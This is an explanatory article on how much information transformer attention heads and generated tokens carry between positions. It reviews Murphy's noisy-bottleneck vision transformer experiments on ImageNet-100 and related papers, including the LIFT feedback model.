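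cost = ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The natural logarithm gives the cost in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. If μ is 0 and s is 1 for every patch, the number is pure noise and the cost is zero. If μ is 2 and s is 0.1, the number is much more precise and costs 3.8 nats. Training minimises

total loss = classification loss + β × sum of the costs

where the sum covers every head and patch, and the researcher chooses β. A large β makes communication expensive. Guessing at random among 100 classes gives a classification loss of 4.6 nats. With β at 10, transmitting just 0.46 nats per image would add a penalty of the same size.

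The average KL divergence is an upper bound on the information in a head's message. If the encoder gave every patch a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the divergence would be 2 nats per patch even though the message never varied. Penalizing the divergence during training discourages this kind of waste. The sum can still overstate how much distinct information the patches exchange, because it counts a fact 100 times if a head sends it to 100 patches. A head can also attend to the patch it writes to, and the sum then includes information that patch already had.

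### From separate patches to full attention

Murphy trained the models on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The classifier averages the final streams of all patches, so the model can combine information from different patches even without attention. Without attention, it classified 69.2% of the validation images correctly, only nine percentage points below the unmodified transformer's 78.2%.

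Communicating a total of about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two points, and about one nat per patch raised it by roughly two more. Each image has 196 patches, so these amounts are about 28 and 280 bits per image. Over much of the range, accuracy increased roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount communicated, so each further point took several times as much communication. With β at zero, the models came within about one point of the unmodified transformer. If the trend continued up to that level, reaching it would take roughly 100 nats per patch or more.

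The patches also agreed more as the penalty on communication, β, decreased. Without attention, their top choices in a single image often covered the equivalent of more than 50 classes, and individual patches gave more extreme scores than in the unmodified model. Lowering β moved both measures smoothly towards the unmodified model's values.

### Depth, heads and patches

At high values of β, most heads transmitted almost nothing. Murphy counted a head as active if its message carried more than 0.01 nats for at least one patch in the validation set. By this generous criterion, one head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1, and all 36 at β = 0.01.

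The single active head at β = 10 was in the last layer, where its message could affect the votes almost directly. It used only one of its available random numbers, and 99% of patches received an update of less than 0.5 nats. In every model with β ≥ 1, most patches received the same empty update. By β = 0.01, most patches received a message that depended on the image.

The head seemed to signal whether a patch resembled others in the image. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 patches and copied each to 4, 16 or 64 other places in its image. The more copies there were, the further the head's average message shifted in one direction. Training from two other random starting points produced heads with similar behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on a single run. At β = 4, the closest match was also in the last layer, but at β = 1 a weaker match appeared in the seventh layer. It is plausible that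 repetition would be communicated first, because detecting it requires information from other patches and a single number can express it.

Here a low-information channel was also low-dimensional, but the penalty has no term for the number of dimensions. Two numbers carrying 0.5 nats each add as much to the penalty as one number carrying 1 nat. The active heads at high β often used only one or two numbers, presumably because the messages worth sending were simple.

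*Transformers as Communication Systems*, an ICML 2026 paper, appears to be a revised version of Murphy's February 2026 preprint, so it should not count as an independent replication. Its abstract describes the same bottlenecks and data set, mostly in the same words. The paper adds models trained without class labels and a closer analysis of how information is divided among layers, heads and patches.

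### Enough communication and actual communication

Murphy's experiment measures how much accuracy a model can reach with a given amount of communication. An ordinary model is trained without a penalty on communication, so it may transmit far more than it needs, or solve the task with different messages. Adding bottlenecks to a trained model would come closer to measuring what it uses, but Murphy points out that the model would then run under conditions that were absent from its training.

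The bottlenecks also don't restrict the MLPs or the skip connection, which can carry an unlimited amount of information from layer to layer within each patch. Even the model with one active head could use all 192 dimensions of its stream, so the experiment tests communication between positions and can't reveal a bottleneck between layers.

The benefit of attention is small partly because many objects in this task can be recognised from separate patches. A language model without attention would have to predict each token from only the one before it, and would do much worse. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) argue that language models fail at reasoning over large parts of their input because too little information passes accurately between positions. They support this with a theoretical model in which the limited bandwidth of attention heads is assumed, not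 measured.

*Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin et al., 2026) measures compression in ordinary trained language models. It reports that pre-training brings these models close to the theoretical optimum for predicting the text that follows, and that models closer to the optimum do better on a wide range of benchmarks. For a network without noise, however, the number of bits depends on how the method limits precision. The same principle underlies the information-bottleneck account of monkeys' decisions, but those recordings already contain noise.

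### Seventeen bits per generated token

Text generation has a limit that doesn't depend on any choice of noise. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) distinguishes two ways for information to reach later positions. Attention lets a layer read what earlier layers computed at the current and previous positions, so information moves only up the stack. A result from the last layer can reach the lowest layers only by affecting the choice of the next token, which the model then reads as input. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits.

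Random sampling reduces the useful information in the sampled token. If the final state makes two tokens equally likely, choosing between them adds one bit of randomness that contains no information about the state.

This channel is narrow in bits but not in dimensions. The embeddings of 100,000 tokens can span all 4,096 dimensions of a stream, so counting dimensions would not reveal the bottleneck.

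The limit applies to each token, so 100 generated tokens can carry up to about 1,700 bits back to the lowest layers. Attention also keeps the earlier streams available to higher layers. The restriction matters when a lower layer needs something that the model computed in a higher layer. For example, a question may require the model to identify a person and then that person's birthplace. If it identifies the person too near the top of the stack, too few layers remain to find the birthplace. Tirosh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which feeding the higher layer's result back into a lower layer corrected up to 66% of such failures.

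Their own model, LIFT, feeds back more than the chosen token. It averages the embeddings of the 1,024 most likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and combines the result with the chosen token's embedding. The average is a continuous vector, so only numerical precision limits how many bits it can carry. LIFT language models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters outperformed standard transformers trained on the same number of tokens. They matched or outperformed transformers trained with the same amount of computation. The gains were largest on procedural tasks, such as arithmetic with several numbers and continuing a pattern.

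In a separate experiment, Tirosh and colleagues trained much smaller models to track repeated shuffles of five objects. A standard two-layer transformer handled up to six shuffles but did no better than chance with twelve or more, even after eight times as much training as LIFT. A LIFT model trained with the help of a recurrent model solved sequences of every length up to 16 shuffles, the longest in its training data, and was right 96% of the time with 32.

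However, five objects have only 120 possible arrangements, so an arrangement takes 6.9 bits and would fit in one token. The standard transformer had to answer in a single pass without writing intermediate tokens, so it couldn't use the token channel. The experiment shows that a path from the top of the stack back to the bottom helps, but not that making the path wider than 17 bits helps. Letting the standard transformer write down the arrangement after each shuffle would separate these two effects.
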